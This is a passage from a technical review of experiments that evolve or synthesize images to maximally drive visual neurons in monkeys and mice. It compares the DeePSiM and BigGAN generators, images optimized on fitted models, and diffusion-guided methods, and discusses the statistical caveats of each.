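Ponce and colleagues mixed the photographs into every generation partly to measure such changes. Responses to the photographs declined only slightly in most experiments, and in Ri-10 the decline was less than a third of the rise for evolved images. The decline also affects the maxima less than the averages, because the comparison covered all generations and therefore included any strong early response to a photograph.

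Mixing the two kinds of image also guards against slow changes in the recording or in the monkey's alertness. When the recording changed too much for mixing to compensate, the experimenters discarded the affected generations: the first 15 in one experiment, the first 17 in another and the last 35 in a third.

The experiments had no comparable control for repeated exposure to similar evolved images. As a search converges, its images come to share features, which the monkey sees thousands of times within a few hours. If the neuron adapts to these features, the late images score lower than they would after a rest, and the scores understate how strongly the images can drive it. Exposure could in principle also raise the response, but the photographs provide evidence against this, since responses to them did not consistently increase over many repetitions. A rise of 25 to 84 spikes per second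 is also hard to explain by familiarity alone.

### Too few photographs

For network units, Xiao and Kreiman could search more than 1.4 million photographs, while the larger of the two sets in the monkey study held 2,550. The goldfish unit gives a rough idea of how much that difference could matter. If its best activation grows by about 4.6 with every tenfold increase in photographs, the best of 2,550 would activate it to about 28. The best in all of ImageNet activates it to 40.55, which is 45 percent higher, and would be 87 percent higher than the best of 108 photographs.

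If Ri-10's best photograph improved by 45 percent in the same way, it would evoke about 151 spikes per second, and the evolved image, at 130.3, would no longer be a super stimulus. An improvement that large is unlikely because the laboratory's set, unlike a small random sample of ImageNet, had plenty of the relevant pictures, which were monkeys and faces. A smaller gain might still erase the evolved image's advantage, since 25 percent would be enough.

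The choice of photographs matters as well as their number. Ge-7's best photograph showed a masked worker from the monkeys' own building, and a general collection such as ImageNet could easily lack anything as effective. If the experimenters had left out pictures of their colleagues, the evolved images might well have outperformed the photographs for Ge-7. Using 2,550 photographs instead of 108 reduces this risk, but even the larger set may lack the right photograph for some neurons.

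### Moving, resizing and rotating the images

Inferotemporal neurons usually keep their preferences when an image changes position or size. Ponce and colleagues tested whether this also holds for evolved images. They showed monkeys Ri and Gu three photographs and three evolved images at three positions, at widths of 1, 2 and 4 degrees of visual angle, and at four rotations between 0 and 80 degrees. They ranked the images by each neuron's response under each condition and measured how well the rankings agreed.

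The rankings were more stable for the photographs. Ponce and colleagues suggest that a neuron's tolerance to such changes may depend on how effective the test images are, and may be lowest for the most effective ones.

The choice of images offers a simpler explanation. As measured by a layer of AlexNet, one photograph was very similar to the evolved image, one was moderately similar, and one was as different as possible. The three evolved images all came from the last generation. One would therefore expect the photographs to evoke very different firing rates and the evolved images to evoke nearly equal ones. Noise changes a ranking much more easily when the true values are close.

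Suppose that the photographs evoke 45, 25 and 5 spikes per second, the evolved images evoke 60, 58 and 56, and each measured average has a standard error of 5. Noise will then reverse the order of two neighbouring photographs about 0.2 percent of the time, but the order of two neighbouring evolved images about 39 percent of the time. The rankings of the evolved images would therefore agree poorly even if the neuron were completely tolerant. A fairer test would use photographs and evolved images that evoke the same spread of responses.

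The result could still be partly real. The search scored every image at a single position, size and orientation, so it did not favor features that also work elsewhere. An evolved image may therefore combine features the neuron responds to in general with details that increase its response only at that position.

### Further along an axis, or just a better fit

Ponce and colleagues suggest that the evolved images lie further along tuning axes, such as the size of the eyes in a face, than anything the animal would normally see. They cite earlier studies in which neurons responded more to distorted versions of effective pictures than to the originals. In the preprint, they proposed that the evolved images were more effective than anything the animal would ever encounter. In the published paper, they say more cautiously that the images were more effective than "most or all" of the photographs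 in an extensive collection.

Evolved images don't beat good photographs in most neurons, so they don't generally go beyond natural ones. They drove clearly stronger responses than photographs in about half of the published experiments and in 28 percent of Xiao's later sessions. For Ge-7, a picture of someone the monkey saw every day did at least as well as the evolved images. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) evolved images for neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects. They found that these images were on the whole about as effective as photographs of faces, with some striking exceptions. One neuron averaged 64 spikes per second for its last generation of evolved images, 26 for human faces and 18 for monkey faces. The idea of an extended axis may suit neurons like that one, but it doesn't describe the typical case.

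Xiao suggests that the frequent ties may reflect a plateau, a large set of different images that all excite the neuron about equally. Xiao adds that there may be much stronger images that no method has yet found. If there is a plateau, an evolved image that ties with a photograph would be one of a varied set, and would be weak evidence of which features the neuron needs.

An evolved image can clearly beat the best photograph even if the neuron's response doesn't keep rising as features are exaggerated. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, found smooth, bell-shaped tuning around the images that maximize a neuron's response. If Ri-10's evolved image is at the peak, its relative activation of 1.25 would put the best photograph only about 0.67 of the bell's width away, by the bell formula from earlier. The evolved image would then fit the neuron better without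 exaggerating any feature, and pushing the same features further would lower the response.

An evolved image can also drive a neuron more strongly than a photograph because of where its features are. In the examples that Ponce and colleagues show from five monkeys, a consistent figure appeared in the half of the image opposite the recorded side of the brain, where these neurons respond best. The search could move a feature to the most effective spot, but the features in a photograph were fixed in place. A photograph of a monkey might have the right features and still drive the neuron less because the face is a degree too far to the right. Contrast could also favor evolved images, since DeePSiM searches tend to raise it and the study describes no step to equalize it.

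Showing the best photographs at several positions, sizes and contrasts would test both explanations. If some version of a photograph excited the neuron as strongly as the evolved image, the evolved image need not contain anything more extreme than the natural world does. The tolerance experiment moved and resized only three photographs, selected for their varying resemblance to the evolved image, not for how strongly they excited the neuron.

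## Monkey neurons: a texture generator against an object generator

The 2019 monkey experiments used only DeePSiM, so they couldn't show what another generator would have found for the same neuron. In 2026, Wang and Ponce made that comparison by using each neuron's responses to guide two searches at once, one through DeePSiM's textures and one through BigGAN's photorealistic objects. They recorded from primary visual cortex (V1), the intermediate area V4, and posterior inferotemporal cortex, the rear part of the late region where the earlier searches took place.

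### Two searches sharing one neuron

Each day the researchers picked one responsive site in one of two monkeys and placed the images over its receptive field. Each of the two searches had its own copy of CMA-ES and began with 30 images. The researchers showed both searches' images in random order, mixed with ten fixed reference pictures. Each copy of CMA-ES received only the scores of its own images.

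As in the earlier monkey experiments, mixing the images from the two searches keeps the firing rates comparable. If an electrode shifts halfway through a session and picks up 20 percent fewer spikes, the measured rates drop by 20 percent in both searches. If the searches had run back to back, only the second would have been affected.

The two searches still differed despite the mixing. BigGAN's code is far shorter than DeePSiM's, and Wang and Ponce had to use a much smaller step size for BigGAN, which they tuned beforehand on network units. DeePSiM also started from shapeless grey textures, while BigGAN started from coloured, object-like pictures.

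Wang and Ponce kept 154 of 170 paired sessions, dropping those with unstable recordings or fewer than 15 generations. The kept sessions came from fewer than 90 electrode locations, so some locations count several times.

### Success by area

Wang and Ponce called a search successful if the firing rate in some pair of consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two (p < 0.01). The table also shows how often both searches succeeded in the same session. That count comes from Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds* (2023), which analyses the same sessions.

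| Area | DeePSiM succeeded | BigGAN succeeded | Both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 | 52 of 106 |

The criterion is generous because it uses the best pair of generations, so noise has many chances to produce a rise. When Wang used the last two generations instead, success rates fell but the pattern across areas stayed much the same. BigGAN's total also depends on the significance threshold, rising from 85 sessions to 104 at p < 0.05, while DeePSiM's rises only from 114 to 116. Two of the V1 searches with BigGAN then count as successes, so its zero in V1 partly reflects the threshold Wang and Ponce chose.

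Wang and Ponce describe the two generators as converging along the visual pathway, with textures becoming harder to optimize and objects easier. Between V4 and inferotemporal cortex, most of the convergence comes from DeePSiM, whose success rate falls from 97 to 63 percent. BigGAN's rises only from 53 to 61 percent, an increase that chance could easily produce with samples of this size. BigGAN improves clearly only from V1 to V4.

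In inferotemporal cortex, the two searches also tended to succeed or fail together. Both succeeded in 52 of the 106 sessions, compared with about 41 expected if their outcomes were independent, and neither succeeded in 26. Wang and Ponce suggest that some sites responded more strongly or gave a cleaner signal, which would help any search. When both searches fail, the cause may therefore be a weak response or a poor signal, so the failure is weak evidence about either generator.

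A likely reason for BigGAN's failure in V1 is that a V1 neuron responds only to a small patch of the picture, while a change in BigGAN's code alters the whole object, so the search can't easily adjust that patch alone. This would be a search shortfall. A shortfall in range seems unlikely, since BigGAN imitates photographs, which are full of the edges and fine patterns that V1 neurons respond to, but the experiment can't rule out some.

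### Starting and final firing rates

A success rate measures only whether the response rose, so it can penalize a generator whose first images already evoked strong responses. BigGAN's first images drove neurons more strongly than DeePSiM's in all three areas, which Wang attributes to the colour and objects in BigGAN's images. In V1 and V4, BigGAN was significantly ahead in about 40 percent of sessions at first, but in almost none after two or three generations.

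By the end of the searches, DeePSiM's images drove V1 and V4 neurons more strongly than BigGAN's. To compare sessions, Wang and Ponce divided each firing rate by the highest generation average that either generator had reached. In the 24 V4 sessions where both searches succeeded, the final average was 0.898 for DeePSiM and 0.784 for BigGAN, about 13 percent lower. The gap across all V4 neurons is probably larger, because this comparison leaves out every session in which BigGAN failed.

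In the 61 inferotemporal sessions where both searches succeeded, the averages were 0.821 for DeePSiM and 0.820 for BigGAN. Each has a standard error of about 0.02, so a true difference of several percent could have gone unnoticed. When sessions in which only one search succeeded are included, the comparison slightly favours BigGAN for monkey A's neurons and shows no clear difference for monkey B's.

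The average responses to the two kinds of image were equal, but many sites responded more to one kind than the other. In more than 40 percent of the inferotemporal experiments, the response to BigGAN's images stayed higher throughout, so other sites must have responded more to DeePSiM's for the averages to come out equal. Some neurons probably did respond equally to both, but we can't tell how many from the average alone.

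Search speed followed a similar pattern. Wang and Ponce counted the generations a successful search needed to reach 80 percent of its total gain. For DeePSiM, the count rose from 10.1 in V1 to 14.3 in V4 and 22.1 in inferotemporal cortex. In the 52 inferotemporal sessions where both searches met the stricter criterion, BigGAN needed 17.7 generations and DeePSiM 22.3. Wang and Ponce take faster progress as a sign that a generator's code suits the neuron. BigGAN's shorter code may also have helped, because its search had far fewer numbers to adjust.

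### Different pictures with a shared patch

At one inferotemporal site in monkey A, the DeePSiM search ended with a brown curved surface on a plain background. The BigGAN search started from something like an alpaca and ended with a bird-like creature on grass. The two final images look very different overall, but the bird's neck has a curved edge like the one in the DeePSiM image. The firing rates they evoked did not differ significantly (p = 0.33).

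A site in monkey B gave a similar result. BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSiM produced a jumble of colours with an orange-red spot in the same place. The DeePSiM images suggest that a curve was enough to drive the first site and a coloured spot was enough to drive the second. Someone who saw only the BigGAN images might conclude that the first site responds to birds and the second to some kind of fruit.

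A neuron might also respond to two unrelated things, and the resemblance would then be coincidental or imagined. To test this, Wang and Ponce divided each image into a 13 by 13 grid. At each location, they used AlexNet's features to predict the neuron's response across all the images in a search. The locations where the prediction worked well formed an attribution mask, a map of where the important part of the picture probably was.

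Masks from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same site, compared with 0.004 when they came from different sites. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 6 × 10⁻⁷), but at a correlation of 0.13, one mask accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the other. Same-site correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.60.

Even a high mask correlation would show only that both images had something important in the same place. Any neuron that responds best to a particular part of the screen should produce that result, whatever the images contain there. Wang and Ponce also compared which AlexNet features predicted the response within the most important region, which is a closer test of whether the content matched. The median correlation was 0.034 for searches driven by the same site and 0.003 for searches driven by different sites. By their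 measure of effect size, a same-site pair would have a higher correlation than a different-site pair about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Whole-image comparisons gave equally small differences. Wang and Ponce passed the best image from each search through a ResNet50 and measured the cosine similarity between their features. It averaged 0.414 for images from the same site and 0.397 for mismatched pairs. The standard deviations were about 0.08, so a same-site pair would be more similar than a mismatched pair only about 56 percent of the time. They also fitted a model to each search and used it to make images that emphasized the important features. Comparing these images raised the figure to about 59 percent with the best network they tried.

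To look for small patches of high similarity, Wang and Ponce also scored each pair of images by the highest local average in its similarity map. The score averaged 0.0017 for same-site pairs and 0.0016 for the others, and they interpret this as evidence that the resemblance is local. But the score would also rise if the two images were slightly more alike everywhere.

Small numbers are to be expected even if the motif is real, because it may fill only a small part of the picture and the two generators draw everything else in very different styles. The whole-image comparison also included all 154 sessions, even though the search had failed in many of them and the final image meant little. Still, the evidence that neurons generally share a motif across the two generators is much weaker than the curved neck and the orange-red spot suggest. The measurements show that the two images have something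 in common more often than expected by chance, but not that this common part makes each image effective. Testing that would require showing the part alone or removing it from both images.

Two images that drive a neuron equally hard may look no more alike than two that don't. Among 87 sessions in which both searches succeeded, the difference in firing rate between the two best images did not significantly predict how similar the images were (correlation −0.10, p = 0.37). The difference in how the two responses unfolded over time predicted similarity somewhat better (−0.29, p = 0.006).

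### Early and late responses

Each score in these searches averaged the response from 50 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, which hid a consistent difference in timing. In inferotemporal cortex, DeePSiM's images drove the stronger response between about 50 and 90 milliseconds, and BigGAN's did from about 110 milliseconds on. In V4, DeePSiM's images drove the stronger response until about 110 milliseconds, after which the two were about equal.

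Suppose that a neuron responds to the two optimized images as follows:

| Image | 50 to 100 ms | 100 to 200 ms |
|---|---|---|
| DeePSiM | 120 spikes per second | 70 spikes per second |
| BigGAN | 90 spikes per second | 85 spikes per second |

Both images score 86.7 when the response is averaged from 50 to 200 milliseconds. Averaging from 50 to 150 milliseconds would give 95 for DeePSiM and 87.5 for BigGAN. Averaging from 70 to 200 milliseconds, as Ponce and colleagues did in 2019, would give 81.5 for DeePSiM and 86.2 for BigGAN. The equality that Wang and Ponce found in inferotemporal cortex therefore depends partly on their choice of window.

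The time window also affects which images the search produces, because the search keeps whatever raises the score. A search scored only on the first 50 milliseconds of the response might well produce different images. *Response dynamics in macaque ventral stream recapitulate the visual hierarchy* supports this possibility with recordings from inferotemporal cortex, where it reports that different images evoked the strongest response at different times. The best images for the early part of the response were simpler or had fewer parts than the best images for the later part.

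Wang offers a similar explanation. The early response may add up separate features, which DeePSiM can easily produce in any arrangement. The later response may depend more on how the features fit together, and BigGAN's objects are more coherent. This is plausible but untested. Contrast could also contribute, because visual neurons tend to respond later to lower-contrast images, and DeePSiM searches tend to raise contrast. Showing both images at equal contrast would help separate the two explanations.

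### Bells and ramps around the optimized images

If a search has reached a peak, the response should fall in every direction around the final image. Wang and Ponce tested this with DeePSiM in their 2022 study and found smooth, bell-shaped tuning. After each search, Wang reports, they took the three directions in which the code had varied most and laid out a grid of images on a half-sphere around the final one. A bell-shaped surface fitted to the responses explained a median of 72 percent of their variation, while noise would have limited even a perfect model to about 88 percent.

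The bell-shaped tuning curves narrowed along the visual pathway. If the peaks are round, the average widths Wang reports imply that turning the code by about 88 degrees halves a V1 neuron's response above baseline, compared with 52 degrees in V4 and 38 in inferotemporal cortex.

Every image on the half-sphere had a code of the same length, so these maps don't show how responses change with code length, which mainly controls contrast in DeePSiM. A response that kept rising with contrast would still look like a bell. A bell shape also shows only that the search reached a local peak, and there may be a higher one elsewhere.

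In 2026, Wang and Ponce looked for peaks in BigGAN's images as well, this time in four monkeys. Starting from the final image of a search, they moved along up to 20 directions in the code and chose nine images on each, spaced by how different they looked. Of nearly 1,100 directions, 445 changed the firing rate significantly. The shapes along those 445 depended on how well the preceding search had gone:

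| Preceding search | Directions with an effect | Bell | Ramp | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the firing rate strongly | 342 | 52% | 12% | 36% |
| Did not | 103 | 25% | 36% | 39% |

A ramp means that the response was still rising at the last image tested, which is direct evidence that the search missed a stronger image BigGAN could produce. Ramps were three times as common after the weaker searches. Similarly, Wang's dissertation reports that with DeePSiM, neurons recorded during a search but not used to steer it more often showed ramps around the final image, presumably because that image lay far from their own peaks.

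These results may help explain why some studies of face cells report ramps. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* also describes graded responses in V4, where a model predicts that many neurons respond steadily more as images become more like the neuron's most exciting image and less like its least exciting one. Bell-shaped tuning around one optimized image doesn't prove that every such rise ends in a peak.

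The successful BigGAN searches did not all stop at a peak either. The final image evoked the highest response of the nine on only 25 percent of the directions with an effect, compared with the 11 percent expected by chance. The monkeys saw each image only five to seven times, so noise must have moved some of the peaks, but some searches probably stopped a little short. After the weaker searches, the highest response was on average 0.253 from the centre on the scale of visual difference, almost exactly the distance expected if it fell at random among the nine positions.

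The same experiments reduce a concern about the 2019 study, that neurons may adapt to features shown thousands of times during a search. In 37 sessions, Wang and Ponce showed the central image more than 50 times. Only three recording channels showed a significant trend, and in each the response rose slightly. But these repetitions came after the search, so any adaptation may already have levelled off.

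### What a smaller range costs a neuron

BigGAN and DeePSiM differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of a limited range. Wang's dissertation describes a cleaner test that uses only DeePSiM. Each neuron's responses again guided two interleaved searches, one over all 4,096 dimensions of the code and the other over only 50, chosen at random.

In V1 and the neighbouring area V2, the restricted search raised the firing rate as much as the full search, with an average ratio of 1.01. The ratio was 0.84 in V4 and 0.71 in inferotemporal cortex. Searching 50 dimensions should be easier than searching the full space, so the 29 percent loss in inferotemporal cortex is probably due to the narrower range of images, and the loss from range alone may be larger. The generator prior therefore matters more for neurons that need a specific combination of features. For early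 neurons, even a tiny random slice of DeePSiM's range contains images that drive them about as strongly as the best the full search finds.

### Why network units still favoured textures

Network units favoured DeePSiM in every layer, while inferotemporal neurons showed no preference on average. Wang and Ponce conclude that current networks do not capture the full flexibility of the primate visual system.

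The searches could account for part of the contrast between units and neurons. DeePSiM took longer to overtake BigGAN in deep layers than in early ones, so a shorter or less efficient search would have made deep units look more like inferotemporal neurons. Noise makes a search less efficient, and in earlier tests on deep AlexNet units it cut the activation that CMA-ES reached with DeePSiM by about half. If noise does less harm to a search over BigGAN's 256 numbers, it could erase DeePSiM's lead in inferotemporal cortex even if neurons and units have the same preferences. This would also fit the fall in DeePSiM's success rate between V4 and inferotemporal cortex.

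Noise is a weaker explanation for the late response. From about 110 milliseconds on, inferotemporal neurons fired more to BigGAN's images than to DeePSiM's. Units in standard networks give one number per image, so they have no late response to compare. Repeating the paired searches on deep network units, with neuron-like noise and the same number of images, would show how much of the difference between networks and monkeys remains. If DeePSiM's images still drove the units clearly more strongly, that would be much stronger evidence that the difference is real.

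## Animal neurons: images optimized on a fitted model

In an evolution experiment, the neuron's response to each image is that image's score. A session yields only a few thousand noisy scores, so a search over raw pixels is unlikely to succeed. Neuroscientists can still test pixel-space optima on real neurons by using a fitted model. They record a neuron's responses to photographs and fit a network that predicts those responses. They then optimize an image on the network, which supplies gradients and has no noise, and show the animal only the finished image.

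This route also saves recording time, because an evolution experiment usually optimizes images for one site at a time, whereas one set of photographs provides data on every neuron recorded at once. But the search maximizes the model's predicted response, which may differ from the neuron's actual response. The model is therefore a third possible source of lost activation, besides the generator's range and the search.

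### What model error does to a search

Let a(x) be the neuron's true response to an image and m(x) the model's prediction. Let g be the image that the search finds on the model, and b the image in the same search space that would excite the neuron most. Then

a(b) − a(g) = [a(b) − m(b)] + [m(b) − m(g)] + [m(g) − a(g)]

If the search found the model's maximum, the middle bracket can't be positive. Any loss must then come from the model predicting too little for b, too much for g, or both.

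The model is likely to overpredict for the same reason that the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. The search selects g partly because the model's error on g happens to be positive. Running the model again doesn't help, because it makes the same error every time.

The error can be large even if the model predicts responses to photographs very well. Suppose an image has only two ingredients, a coarse pattern of strength x₁ and a fine pattern of strength x₂. Across photographs, x₁ and x₂ vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The neuron responds to the coarse pattern alone, so a(x) = x₁, but the fitted model is m(x) = x₁ + 2x₂. Its predictions for photographs still correlate with the true responses at 0.98, because x₂ varies much less than x₁.

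For images of length r, the model's best image is (0.45r, 0.89r), with a predicted response of 2.24r. The neuron's actual response is 0.45r, less than half of the r that a purely coarse image would evoke. If the fine pattern can be at most a tenth as strong as the coarse one, roughly the proportion in photographs, the model's best image becomes about (0.995r, 0.1r). The predicted response falls to 1.19r, and the actual response rises to 0.995r.

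A generator could help in the same way, by lowering the predicted response but raising the real one. But if the neuron did respond to x₁ + 2x₂, the same limit would cut its response from 2.24r to 1.19r. The two neurons respond almost identically to photographs, so an experimenter would have to show the optimized images to tell them apart.

### Mouse primary visual cortex

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, tried this method on V1 in five mice:

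1. They showed each mouse 5,000 grey photographs once each and another 100 ten times each. A microscope tracked more than 2,000 neurons through a fluorescent protein that brightens when a cell is active.
2. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response, with adjustments for eye position, pupil size and running.
3. For 150 neurons in each mouse, they started from random noise and followed the gradient of the predicted response, averaged over four separately trained copies of the network. They blurred the image after every step.
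4. On later days, they located the same neurons and showed the mouse each optimized image 20 times.

Because of the blurring, these images are regularized optima. The search space was also small, since the model took images of 64 by 36 pixels, or 2,304 grey values, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in a DeePSiM code. Searches from different random starts ended at much the same image, so they probably came close to the model's maximum.

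The table compares recorded responses to the optimized images with responses to four alternatives. The linear image comes from a version of the model without nonlinear steps. A Gabor pattern is a striped patch that fades at the edges, which textbooks describe as what a V1 neuron prefers.

| Compared with | Neurons | Optimized image stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
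| Linear image | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, masked | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, unmasked | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The masked photograph showed only the region that the optimized image covered. Walker and colleagues matched its average brightness and contrast to the optimized image's, so differences in these properties can't explain any difference in response between the two images. Such differences remain a possible explanation for many DeePSiM results.

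The optimized image drove a stronger response than the masked photograph in 76 percent of neurons, but the advantage was significant in only 35 percent. If the two images were equally effective for every neuron, chance would produce about four significant results in each direction. Eleven neurons responded significantly more to the photograph, so some of those differences are probably real. All the comparisons with photographs and Gabor patterns come from one mouse, and the study reports counts of neurons but no average response ratio.

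The photographs were also at a disadvantage because Walker and colleagues used the model to choose them. For each neuron, the team showed only the photograph with the highest predicted response out of 5,000 new ones, and another of the 5,000 may have excited the neuron more. The team had also selected neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted well, so the method would probably do worse on a random sample.

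Few photographs came close to the optimum, based on responses predicted by the model rather than recorded from neurons. On average, 1.6 percent of the masked photographs exceeded half the predicted response to the optimized image, and only 0.04 percent, or two in 5,000, exceeded three quarters of it.

When Walker and colleagues showed the optimized images to the mice, predicted and recorded responses correlated at 0.68 on average, which is good agreement for responses to single showings. The correlation would be the same if every recorded response were half as large, so it shows that the model ranked the images fairly well but doesn't measure how far the neurons fell short of the predicted peak.

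Later recordings also suggest that models of mouse V1 are reliable near the optimum. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) tested images that differed from a neuron's optimum in ways a model predicted would largely preserve its response. The control images differed from the optimum in random directions and by a smaller amount, measured pixel by pixel, but the neurons responded to them only 55 percent as strongly as to the model's images. The model had therefore identified which changes matter, at least for the neurons tested.

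### Monkey V4

Also in 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo applied the method to macaque V4 in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*. Ren and Bashivan (2024) describe the recordings in a later analysis, *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* The comparison set had 640 grey images, each showing one of 64 computer-rendered objects at a random position, size and angle over an unrelated photograph. The experimenters predicted each site's response from AlexNet's internal activity, then synthesized pixel patterns that should excite that site strongly. These patterns contained curves and textures but no recognizable objects. The monkeys saw each image between 31 and 51 times, so the averaged responses are much less noisy than responses to the single showings in an evolution experiment.

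MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that neurons were on average about 40 percent more active for the synthesized images than for natural images like those used to train the model. The release doesn't specify whether the baseline is each site's response to its best natural picture or to a typical one. If it is the best, the relative activation is about 1.4. A 40 percent margin over the typical response would be unimpressive, because that response is easy to exceed.

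Even then, 640 pictures of objects from eight categories are a small sample of natural images. If a V4 site's best response rose with the number of pictures at the same rate as the goldfish unit's, the best picture in all of ImageNet would excite the site about 60 percent more than the best of the 640, which would more than erase the advantage. V4 sites are probably less selective than the goldfish unit, though, and would gain less.

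The model's accuracy fell sharply on its own images. According to MIT News, it was nearly 90 percent accurate for natural images and about 54 percent for synthesized ones. Ren and Bashivan found a similar drop with a newer network, ResNet50. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, and left out sites with unreliable recordings:

| Correlation | Sites, natural pictures | Sites, synthesized images |
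|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 85% | 38% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15% | 22% |
| Below 0.4 | none | 40% |

The gap appeared across the 38 networks that Ren and Bashivan tested, with typical correlations ranging from 0.68 to 0.84 for natural pictures and from 0.35 to 0.61 for synthesized images.

Ren and Bashivan also fitted a model to the responses to synthesized images. It predicted responses to those images better but had almost no success with natural pictures. The network's features could therefore account for responses to either kind of image fairly well, but fitting to one kind alone did not find a combination of features that worked for both. The two-ingredient example fails in the same way, because photographs barely constrain the weight on the fine pattern.

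The 40 percent gain is consistent with the model's poor predictions for synthesized images. A model can correctly predict that these images will excite a site more than natural pictures do without correctly predicting which of them will excite it most. If so, the search probably missed stronger images that a more accurate model could have found.

### Evolved images against model-optimized images

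Ponce and colleagues compared evolving images directly on neurons with optimizing them on fitted models of the same neurons. They ran four evolution experiments with sites 10 and 12 in monkey Ri and recorded responses to photographs during the same sessions. Using only the responses to photographs, they modeled each site as a weighted sum of the activations in AlexNet's layer fc6. They then optimized images on these models by adjusting pixels freely, adjusting pixels with random shifts at each step, or adjusting the codes of the DeePSiM generator.

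In a fifth experiment, they showed the monkey all three kinds of image along with the evolved images and the best and worst photographs. The monkey saw each of the 1,418 images 25 to 36 times. These were new measurements, as in the retest of Ri-10.

The evolved images drove the sites significantly more strongly than both the model's pixel images and its generator images. The model predicted responses to photographs reasonably well, but it underestimated responses to the evolved images and overestimated responses to the images optimized on it, so both kinds of model error in the formula above were present.

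The generator's range can't explain why images optimized on the model did worse than the evolved images, because both came from the same generator, DeePSiM. The gradient search may have missed some of the model's best images, but the errors in both directions show that the model caused at least part of the difference.

In a separate test, Ponce and colleagues fitted a similar model to one neuron's responses to about 2,500 photographs, then used it to predict the responses to 244 evolved images. The predictions were again too low, although the model did well on photographs not used in the fitting. They got the same result with a second neuron and with other layers of the network.

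Ponce and colleagues call network models of this kind the best available at the time, but some newer ones are probably better for this purpose. In Ren and Bashivan's analysis, the five networks that best predicted V4 responses to synthesized images had all learned to resist adversarial changes, unlike AlexNet. Even these networks predicted responses to synthesized images much less accurately than responses to natural pictures.

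The model also had less relevant data than the evolutionary search, which used thousands of responses to DeePSiM images. The model was fitted only to responses to photographs. Adding the responses to evolved images to the fit could have corrected some of its underprediction. The comparison would be fairer if both methods used the same recordings.

The experiment covered only two sites in one monkey, the same monkey in which evolved images had most often beaten photographs. For those sites, it is strong evidence that using the neuron's responses to guide the search worked better than using a model fitted to photographs. It doesn't show that optimizing through a generator is better than optimizing pixels directly. Ponce and colleagues report that each kind of model image did worse than the evolved images, but they don't report a test comparing the model's generator images with its pixel images.

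### Replacing free pixels with a diffusion model

Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, did compare a generator with a pixel search on the same fitted models. They used models of macaque V4 neurons and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Starting from random noise, their method repeats four steps:

1. The diffusion model estimates the noise in the current image.
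2. The program subtracts that noise to estimate what the finished picture would look like.
3. The neuron's model predicts the response to this estimate and supplies a gradient.
4. The program removes a little noise from the current image and shifts it in the direction that raises the predicted response.

The second step avoids giving the neuron's model noisy pictures. The model was trained only on clean photographs, so its predictions for noisy pictures would be unreliable.

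Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used two kinds of V4 model. One takes its features from a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes. The other learned its features from the neurons' responses and uses attention, which lets it vary which part of the image it reads from. They optimized images for 90 neurons on one set of models, then scored them on a separately trained set of either the same kind or the other kind. The generator-made and pixel-optimized images had the same total contrast. The pixel search was also regularized, because it blurred its gradients to suppress noise.

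| Images optimized on | Scored by | Pixel search | Diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet models | New ResNet models | 11.43 | 11.76 | 3% (not significant) |
| ResNet models | Attention models | 5.51 | 6.53 | 19% |
| Attention models | New attention models | 7.59 | 10.56 | 39% |
| Attention models | ResNet models | 4.42 | 5.50 | 24% |

Every number in the table is a predicted response. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues expect the diffusion images to drive real neurons at least as well as the pixel images, but agreement between models can't show that they do. Both kinds of model learned from the same recordings, mostly of responses to photographs, and may share errors on other images.

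The table suggests that a high predicted response is partly specific to the model used to produce the image. The new ResNet models predicted an average response of 11.76 to diffusion images when other ResNet models had guided the search, but 5.50 when attention models had guided it. For pixel images, the average fell from 11.43 to 4.42. A real neuron differs from both kinds of model, so its response may well be lower than either predicts.

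Diffusion didn't lower the predicted response in these tests. This is consistent with the rule that free pixels have the highest maximum, because the pixel search was regularized and may have stopped before reaching it. The pixel images may also have scored higher on the models that guided the search, but the scores came from new models. Within the diffusion method, giving the neuron's model more influence raised the predicted response but made the images less natural.

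Other studies have used diffusion models with brain recordings but have not measured how strongly the new images drive individual neurons. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) guides a diffusion model with responses that another group recorded from 168 channels in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques. Because these recordings were made before the new images were generated, they don't include the neurons' responses to those images.

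In humans, *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) generates images to activate whole brain regions, but acknowledges that new brain scans are needed to confirm that the images maximize the responses. *MindPilot* (2026) uses EEG, recorded as voltages on the scalp, to guide image generation. Each EEG signal combines the activity of a great many cells, so even a strong effect wouldn't show whether a diffusion image drives a single neuron more strongly than a pixel-space optimum does.

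### Whether a generator keeps the search where the model is reliable

The recordings give some evidence that a restricted search can produce stronger real responses. In the experiment by Ponce and colleagues, pixel images made with random shifts excited the sites more than pixel images made without shifts. The shifts could not have raised the highest response that the model can predict, and in network units such changes usually lower the activation that a search reaches. The most likely explanation is that the shifts removed fine details that raised the model's prediction but did little to increase the neuron's response.

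A generator might provide the same benefit, since diffusion images scored higher on a different kind of model. But no recording described here shows a neuron responding more to a generator's image than to a pixel image optimized on the same model.

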